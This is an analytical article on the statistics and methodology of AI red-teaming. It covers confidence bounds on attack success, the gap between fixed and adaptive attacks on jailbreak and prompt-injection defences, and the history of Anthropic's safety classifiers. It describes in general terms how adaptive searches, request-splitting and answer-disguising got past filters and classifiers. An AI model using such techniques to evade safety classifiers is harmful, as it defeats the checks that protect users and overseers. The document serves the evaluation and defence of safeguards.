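If an attack fails n times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is approximately −p for small p. After 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be 1%, because an attack with that rate fails 300 times in a row about 5% of the time.

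Doctors use the rule for complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember it whenever a published study reports a complication rate of zero. Regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

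Unlike a surgeon, who operates on each patient once, an attacker can keep trying. The next table combines the rule with the best-of-K formula to show how high the chance of at least one success in K attempts could still be after a test that recorded none.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 attempts succeeds at that rate |
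|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

An attacker whose attempts succeed at a rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If a tester makes as many attempts as the attacker will and none succeed, the test still cannot rule out a 95% chance that the attacker will succeed. To rule out a chance above 1%, the tester needs about 300 times as many attempts as the attacker, again with no successes. The true success rate may be far below what these limits imply, or zero, but the lack of successes in the test cannot show that on its own.

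The limits also depend on which requests the tester used. Suppose one request in a thousand always gets a harmful answer and the others never do, for an average rate of 0.1%. An attacker who tries 1,000 requests at random has a 63% chance of success, but one who repeats a single random request 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance. A tester who fails 300 times on one request therefore learns almost nothing about other requests. Feng and colleagues derive separate formulas for these two situations.

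A judge that misses real successes further weakens the evidence from a rate of zero. If it detects only 60% of them, 300 apparent failures put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of detected successes, but the true rate could be about 1.7%.

### How large a test has to be

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur sets three conditions for using a test to draw conclusions about a deployed system. The test must have enough trials (statistical sufficiency), its inputs must represent those the system will receive (distributional validity), and passing must reflect resistance to harmful requests in general, not just to the wordings tested (structural generalization).

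For the first condition, Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the system gives harmful answers at some rate p, or at half that rate. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection, and a p of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of 44% afterwards. Reducing the odds by a factor F takes about 2 × ln F / p prompts. The next table gives Kaur's exact numbers and the number of prompts needed to rule out a rate by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

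| What a clean result achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Rules out the higher rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right factor depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the factor in the last row.

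Kaur uses these formulas both to defend and to criticize benchmarks. If a harm occurs about once in 100 prompts, a few hundred prompts give a useful result. For very rare harms, no affordable test is large enough. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures for the most dangerous ones.

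With 520 prompts, a clean result carries more evidence than a single harmful answer once p is above about 0.13%, and Kaur says that it then outweighs the single failure. This holds only until p reaches about 0.27%. Above that, a single harmful answer also favours the lower rate, so neither result outweighs the other. If p is 1%, for example, the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers on average and the lower rate two or three, so seeing only one favours the lower rate.

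Kaur then examined eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none could reliably detect an improvement from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of detecting it would be 23% with AdvBench and 59% with the largest suite. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each of the two systems. These figures are based only on the sizes of the suites and assumed harm rates. Two of the eight suites do not measure harmful answers; one tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions.

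The real situation is probably worse, because many prompts in such suites are variations on one another. If prompts come in groups of m similar ones, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group resemble each other, the effective number of prompts is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If AdvBench's 520 prompts fall into groups of 25 with a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.1, they give about as much information as 153 independent prompts. When no attack succeeds, the rule of three then puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 2% instead of 0.6%.

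To test distributional validity, Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. Most of these people were not attempting an attack, so the comparison does not show whether the prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

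Kaur also reviewed nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025. Only one result included both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and it did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Some later documents are more complete. For example, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 5 successes in 7,124 runs, from which readers can calculate an interval of about 0.02% to 0.16% if the runs were independent.

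### Why adaptive attempts are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, but an adaptive attacker's chances can change after each failure. If pₜ is the chance that attempt t succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the probability of n failures in a row is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Three hundred failures still show that an adaptive attacker's average chance of success over those attempts was probably below about 1%. But they don't put an upper limit on its chance at attempt 301, because by then it may have learned how to get through, as one of Nasr and colleagues' attackers did late in its training.

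Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no memory of the first. Suppose ten campaigns of 1,000 attempts each all fail. Treating the attempts as 10,000 independent trials would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of success per attempt. With ten trials, the correct upper limit on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. After a single failed campaign, the limit is 95%. Calculating such a limit from Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of testing found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would require the number of independent campaigns.

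A failed campaign can be strong evidence that a system is safe if the attacker breaks unsafe systems much more often than safe ones. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failure then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as a clean result on about 4,400 prompts in the earlier comparison between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign would also break 85% of the safe systems, one failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone does not show how strong the evidence from a failure is.

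To estimate these figures, the tester must run the same attacker against a system with a known weakness, just as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample known to be positive. Developers often have suitable systems, but according to Kaur they almost never publish the results. The figure for safe systems is harder to get because the tester would first need a system known to be safe enough.

It also matters whether an attacker can keep partial progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a record of failures shows about a task with several steps. The paper concerns AI agents attempting dangerous tasks, but an attack that must get past several safeguards in turn has a similar structure. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, and the attacker has 100 attempts. If every failure sends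 the attacker back to the start, the chance of completing both steps is about 0.01%. If the attacker keeps the first step after completing it, the chance is about 0.5%.

In one example, a tester sees ten failures at each of four steps and wants to show, at 97.5% confidence, that an attacker's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. These results are enough to show this for an attacker with up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only up to 10 attempts if failures erase none. Automated attackers that store partial successes are closer to the second case.

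Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' limits apply to adaptive attackers, provided the chance of success at each step never rises above the chance in the test, whatever the attacker has learned. A limit on the average chance is not enough. Suppose 1% of campaigns begin with an idea that works at every step, while the rest never succeed. Each step then succeeds 1% of the time on average. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.01% chance of completing two steps in two attempts, but the true chance is 1%. Testing each step separately would not reveal the difference.

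### Whether the rate is only a by-product

A red teamer might reply that attacks are meant to find faults, so the success rate is only a by-product and need not meet the standards of a medical trial. Chouldechova and colleagues largely accept this for red teaming that aims to produce examples. One reproducible jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can start repairing it without knowing how often the jailbreak works. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a 2024 post in which Anthropic described red teaming as a qualitative method that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

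But developers and researchers often use success rates as measurements. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, a forerunner of Chouldechova and colleagues' paper, described a growing use of red teaming to produce numbers for comparing systems. Chu and colleagues ranked 17 jailbreaks by success rate. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 compares the model's prompt injection rate with those of competing models, and the company announced that a new classifier blocked a disputed technique in over 99% of cases. Some of these comparisons are much sounder than others. The models in the system card faced attacks from the same collection, with the same numbers of attempts, but when researchers copy a rival's figure from another paper, both the attacks and the numbers of attempts may differ.

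A successful attack shows the developer a weakness to repair, even if nobody counted the attempts. When the red team finds nothing, the developer learns of no weakness to repair, and the value of the result as evidence of safety depends on how many independent campaigns the testers ran and how often the same attackers succeed against a system with a known weakness.

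## Why fixed tests overstate a defence

The attacks in a static test set are usually older than the defence they test, so they were not designed around how it works. In the 2010s, researchers trying to protect image-recognition systems learned how misleading results from such tests can be.

### The precedent in image recognition

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that a model labels it wrongly, though a person would barely notice the change. By 2017, most attempts to make models label such pictures correctly had failed. Researchers were trying to detect and reject the pictures instead, which is close to what a safety classifier does with text.

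Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten of these detectors. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know it was there. When the attacker knew the detector and its parameters, every attack succeeded, and the pictures needed only about 10% more alteration than without a detector. Attacks tailored to each detector got past all ten. Five gave no extra protection, and the other five gave a little, two of them only on simple pictures.

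A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them disrupted the gradient that standard attacks follow, which made those attacks fail but left the underlying weaknesses in place. The researchers estimated the gradient in other ways and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The designers of one defence had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. The researchers carried out an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell to zero. The other two defences, which trained the model on adversarial examples, held up as well as their designers had claimed.

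Designers then began to run adaptive tests themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and got past every one. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to fit their own. Twelve of the thirteen design teams agreed that the new attacks worked, and one did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

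In all of these studies, the attacker knows how the defence works. This assumption comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) allow a designer to keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the designer can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. What a safety classifier blocks would make a poor secret by this standard, because anyone can learn a lot about it by seeing which requests get through.

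### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the same kind of study for language models. They chose twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate filter models, and two depend on keeping a secret from the attacker.

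For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They mostly used a trained attacker model against the jailbreak defences, which they tested on HarmBench. For most of the prompt injection defences, they used an evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a public test in which an AI agent does office tasks and encounters planted instructions. They also gave the trained attacker the part of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works. A language model therefore did some of the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do, although people still had to design the scoring rules.

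The next table covers the eight defences that are not filters. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, and a dash means the study gives no figure.

| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any outside text | Search | 21% | 95% |
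| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to prevent harmful answers | Trained model | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Trained model | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Trained model | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model behind an agent to do the same | Search | 5% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a second model from a hidden task | Trained model | – | over 80% |
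| MELON | Reruns the agent on a dummy task and compares its actions | Search | 23% | 95% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were tested on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. The figure for Data Sentinel is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defence.

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, including 2% for MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo. The largest change came when Nasr and colleagues combined Spotlighting with the MetaSecAlign model, where the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search 99%. Spotlighting had little to do with the 1% rate, however, as the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time against the same model without Spotlighting, and 28% of the time against Gemini with it.

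An attacker that knew nothing about the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time, because its search happened to find texts that worked only in the real run. Full knowledge of the method raised the rate to 95%.

The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. Judge error is also less of a problem on AgentDojo than in most jailbreak tests, because a program checks whether the agent carried out the planted task.

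### The four filters

The filters are safety classifiers that look for prompt injection. Three, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are built on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model than those behind chatbots. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. During the search, the attacker received each filter's score and verdict. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack. All other results come from 80 AgentDojo cases.

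| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |

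PIGuard is the clearest example of a fixed test overstating how well a filter works. It stopped every fixed attack on Gemini but only 29% of the adaptive ones. PromptGuard and Model Armor did poorly on both tests, and they reduced the success of the fixed attack so little that a fixed test on Gemini would have been enough to show they were weak.

On GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a filter. The adaptive attack revealed differences between the filters. PIGuard and Model Armor lowered its success rate, while PromptGuard made no difference. The rate was slightly higher with Protect AI than with no filter, but the gap is about five cases. The researchers had also left out some cases for Protect AI because it deleted the information the attacker was after.

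PIGuard got better results, but with either PIGuard or Protect AI in place, Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as before. A filter that blocks so much normal work will also block some attacks by accident, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would still protect Gemini at an acceptable false positive rate. They add that many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user's instructions. A filter that caught them would also have to block a lot of harmless text.

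Nasr and colleagues also say that combining several filters did not stop their attacks, but they give detailed results only for individual filters. They still consider filters a useful part of a defence, because filters are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. The study is weaker evidence about larger classifiers such as Anthropic's, which they did not test.

### Why fixed attacks miss so much

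Designers often build a defence using published attacks and then test it on the same or similar attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is likely to overestimate robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined an image defence that changed how the model encodes colours. It had 80% accuracy under the attack its designers had used for both training and testing, but 30% under a different attack. A model trained on adversarial examples without the colour encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model weaker. In most uses of machine learning, a model that has partly memorized its training examples is still useful because new cases tend to resemble old ones, but an attacker looks for cases that don't.

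Published attacks also go out of date as developers train newer models to resist them. GPT-5 Mini blocked every fixed attack without any defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Testing a useless filter on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attacks would therefore have shown an attack success rate of 0%.

Some designers do test their defence with a search algorithm, but they give it a small budget and keep its default settings, which were chosen for other targets. Attacks based on the gradient method GCG reportedly had a 0% success rate in some tests against JBShield, a jailbreak detector that examines a model's internal activity. When Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted GCG to the detector in *Revisiting JBShield*, the average success rate on a small Llama model rose to 46.2%.

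The gap between fixed and adaptive tests can be smaller than in Nasr and colleagues' study. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small open model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strong on the fixed test, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded far more often, but the two studies used different models and attacks, so they do not contradict each other. An adaptive test can also overstate a defence if its attacker is weak.

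### Whether the attackers were too strong

Nasr and colleagues used a different attack for each defence in the twelve-defence study, and often a different test, so they accept that their figures do not rank the defences. PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98%, for instance, come from different attackers with different goals. The choice of attack does not weaken their main conclusion, because one successful method is enough to show that attackers can get past a defence, and a real attacker would also pick the method that suits the target.

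It is hard to say how much of the increase came from adaptation and how much from extra attempts, because the fixed attack was a single template while the search could try up to 800 texts per case. The study did not test 800 attempts that ignored the defence's responses. The distinction matters to anyone who uses the study as evidence for the power of adaptive attackers, but not to a developer who wants to know whether a defence will hold.

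Critics can also object to the amount of computation the attacks use. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but they do not think this describes a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues had made a similar argument about image defences, that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

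The search rarely needed its full query budget. When it got past a filter protecting Gemini, the median number of queries was between 21 and 46. The budget matters more against stronger models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

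In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that the resources an attack requires deserve more attention. Real attackers have limited resources and will not use more on an attack than it is worth, so a defender can succeed by making attacks require more than that. Computer security has long measured this as the work factor, the effort needed to break a system.

But their experiments also show how an attacker can avoid needing much more computation. To reach a 50% success rate, the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on the largest of three versions of the same open model as on the smallest. A simple attack using ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much, so the attacker could switch to templates. Even the gradient attack took at most about three minutes on one graphics processor per request, which would deter hardly anyone. Attackers can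 also switch targets. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research organization FAR.AI rates safeguards by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, warns that people stopped by one model's safeguards may look for another model that helps them.

Raising the cost of an attack may still stop someone with little money who wants one harmful answer, but it helps much less once a well-funded attacker has published a universal jailbreak.

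### What an adaptive test has to include

Carlini and colleagues drew up a checklist for image defences in 2019, and most of it applies to safety classifiers. Together with the advice of Athalye and colleagues and of Nasr and colleagues, it comes to roughly this:

- The designers state which attackers the defence should stop, including what those attackers want, know and can do. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
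- The attacks target the complete, finished system. If the designers change the defence afterwards, they attack it again with the change in mind.
- The attackers use several methods that really differ, and tune each one to the defence. The designers also try to break it by hand.
- The designers check that the attacks work properly. An adaptive attack should do better than a fixed one, and a larger budget should raise the success rate until further attempts add nothing. The same attack should also succeed against a system without the defence.
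- The report says how the defence affects ordinary use. For a classifier, this means showing the trade-off between missed attacks and false positives at different thresholds.
- Other researchers can get the code and the model. The researchers behind *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found it hard to compare their attack with earlier ones because so few had reproducible code.

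Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

Defence papers from 2026 vary widely in how well they meet these requirements. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports its system's detection rate for each of a series of known jailbreak attacks. The overall detection rate was 93.9% on one small model, and the false positive rate on a set of harmless requests was 1.6%. These figures help compare filters on known attacks, but they do not measure how the system would perform against an attack designed for it.

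*Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested a guardrail for commercial AI agents against attackers with inside knowledge. Several language models acted as attackers with three levels of information, and they could try again after a failure. Even with the most useful information, the exact list of requests that the guardrail allows, the most capable attacker failed more than 85% of the time. But the attacker models had safety training of their own and refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so an attacker without that training might have done better.

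Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen cases. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, reviewed this approach and others that enforce rules outside the model, and found that the designers had again relied mostly on fixed attacks. In their small test of Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of permissions, the fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the system and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. By the checklist, an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they used one handwritten template on a weak model, and they do not claim to have shown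 that the defence is robust. Rules about actions also cannot replace a classifier when the harm lies in the answer itself, as with instructions for making a weapon.

After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement detector and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a much harder test than JBShield's designers had reported, but Derya and Sunar designed both the new detector and the attack on it.

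The most thorough of these tests is by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*. Their defence against prompt injection turns outside text into an image before the agent reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. They first tested it with seven fixed attack templates. On AgentDojo, these succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 without the defence and 0.8% with it, so the defence seemed to make almost no difference.

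The researchers then ran two automated attackers, optimized separately against the text and picture versions. They also paid seven experts to attack for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. They pooled all the attacks and counted a case as broken if any attack worked. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 was 97.6% without the defence and 9.5% with it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the defence lowered the rate from 83.3% to 31.0%. The unprotected Claude model had looked safe against the fixed templates, which hid most of the defence's benefit.

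Zhang and colleagues also measured how the defence affects ordinary use. On a test of real programming tasks, the share of problems solved fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for two models with the defence, while a third model did as well as before. Their evaluation falls short of the checklist in one respect, because the stated threat model assumes that the attacker does not know how the system turns text into pictures. The threat model also excludes attacks that arrive as pictures, which the defence does not stop.

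## How deployed classifiers have held up, and what they cost ordinary users

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which have gone through several versions since early 2025, have the fullest public record of attacks on a deployed safety classifier. Anthropic ran most of the tests on its own products, though it paid outsiders to do much of the attacking. It also published refusal rates for real users, so readers can compare how secure each version was with how often it refused requests.

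### Training from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues forbid topics such as buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and allow topics such as common medicines and school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on all these topics. The researchers then have the examples translated, rephrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognize the same content in many forms. They add harmless text from contractors and train the classifier, itself a language model, to distinguish forbidden content from allowed content.

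A developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples instead of collecting real ones. Including examples from the list of allowed topics made the classifiers more than 40% more robust to attack. Harmless examples can help stop attacks because developers limit how many harmless requests a classifier may block. A classifier that can't reliably distinguish school chemistry from dangerous requests needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, which lets more attacks through.

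### The first campaign

Anthropic first tested prototype classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It worked with HackerOne, which runs reward programs for finding security flaws, and invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the system. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. An automated grader scored each answer against a rubric built from an unprotected model's answers, and passed it if it scored at least half as high as those answers.

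None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The best participant reached six by combining several reports. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic cites more than 3,000 hours.

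Some of the partial successes were weaker than they looked, because the highest-scoring attackers had mostly exploited the grader. They either reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless or elicited very long answers that scored points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifier, but a real attacker could also have used the fault.

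They also use a simple calculation to show why partial answers are much less useful than complete ones to someone attempting a long process. It assumes that a person has a 95% chance of completing a step with full instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail. With an unprotected AI model, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps, as the best participant did, and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step falls to 77% and the chance of completing all ten to about 7%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second tries, though the researchers acknowledge that people can recover from some mistakes by asking further questions.

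Sharma and colleagues had set up the prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for a commercial product. The campaign therefore showed that a classifier could withstand months of skilled attack, but it did not show whether one with an acceptable refusal rate could do the same.

### A usable version and a public challenge

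For the next version, the researchers covered only chemical weapons, expanded the list of allowed topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller model. Anthropic reports that, of 10,000 synthetic attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. They also increased compute by 23.7%.

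The 4.4% comes from an unusually large and varied but fixed test. The researchers assembled the attacks from known jailbreaks, their own discoveries and various text transformations, but no attacker revised them after seeing what the classifiers blocked. The researchers had also chosen the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak collection within set limits on false positives, so the result may look better than it would on fresh attacks.

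In February 2025, Anthropic tested a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against adaptive attackers by inviting the public to break it. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Since 339 people also passed the first level, the participant count probably leaves out those who never passed it.

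Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant had to adapt the jailbreak to some questions and supply parts of the last answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

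### Why these results do not contradict each other

People attacked the prototype for two months without finding a universal jailbreak, but someone found one within a week in the public challenge. The two systems were probably quite different. The challenge, like the updated classifiers, covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype covered four kinds of weapon and refused nearly half of all traffic. A system that blocks much less harmless text usually lets more attacks through too.

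Participants in the challenge also got faster feedback. In the first campaign, most could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. In the challenge, an automated grader checked answers as people worked. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and could test instructions only by following them. The challenge was also easier than a real attack because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

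Chance alone could also explain the difference. Suppose the systems were equally strong and attackers found universal jailbreaks at random, once every 3,700 hours on average. The probability of finding none would then be e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%, in 3,000 hours and 28% in 4,720 hours.

The 4.4% is an average over 10,000 synthetic attacks, most of which a determined person would abandon after one failure, whereas the challenge depended on the best jailbreak anyone could find. About 440 of the synthetic attacks succeeded, but no single way of transforming the text worked on all ten questions. An average can therefore be well above zero even if the test set contains no universal jailbreak, and an average close to zero doesn't rule out that a patient attacker could find one.

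### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues continued to attack a system of the original design and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless-looking parts of a long text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. Such attacks also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Someone who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore get poor advice, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

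The researchers responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, and then reduced its cost with a two-stage cascade. For the final version they replaced the first stage with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it calculates thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

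p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The model already has to calculate the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training they average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

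The probe reads all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers set each one to refuse 0.1% of the ordinary chats in WildChat, then ran them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly matching the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. Despite the equal refusal rates on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

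Anthropic then paid people to attack each complete system. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The next table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the last-generation system.

| System | Computing cost | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
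|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. Anthropic estimates its total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

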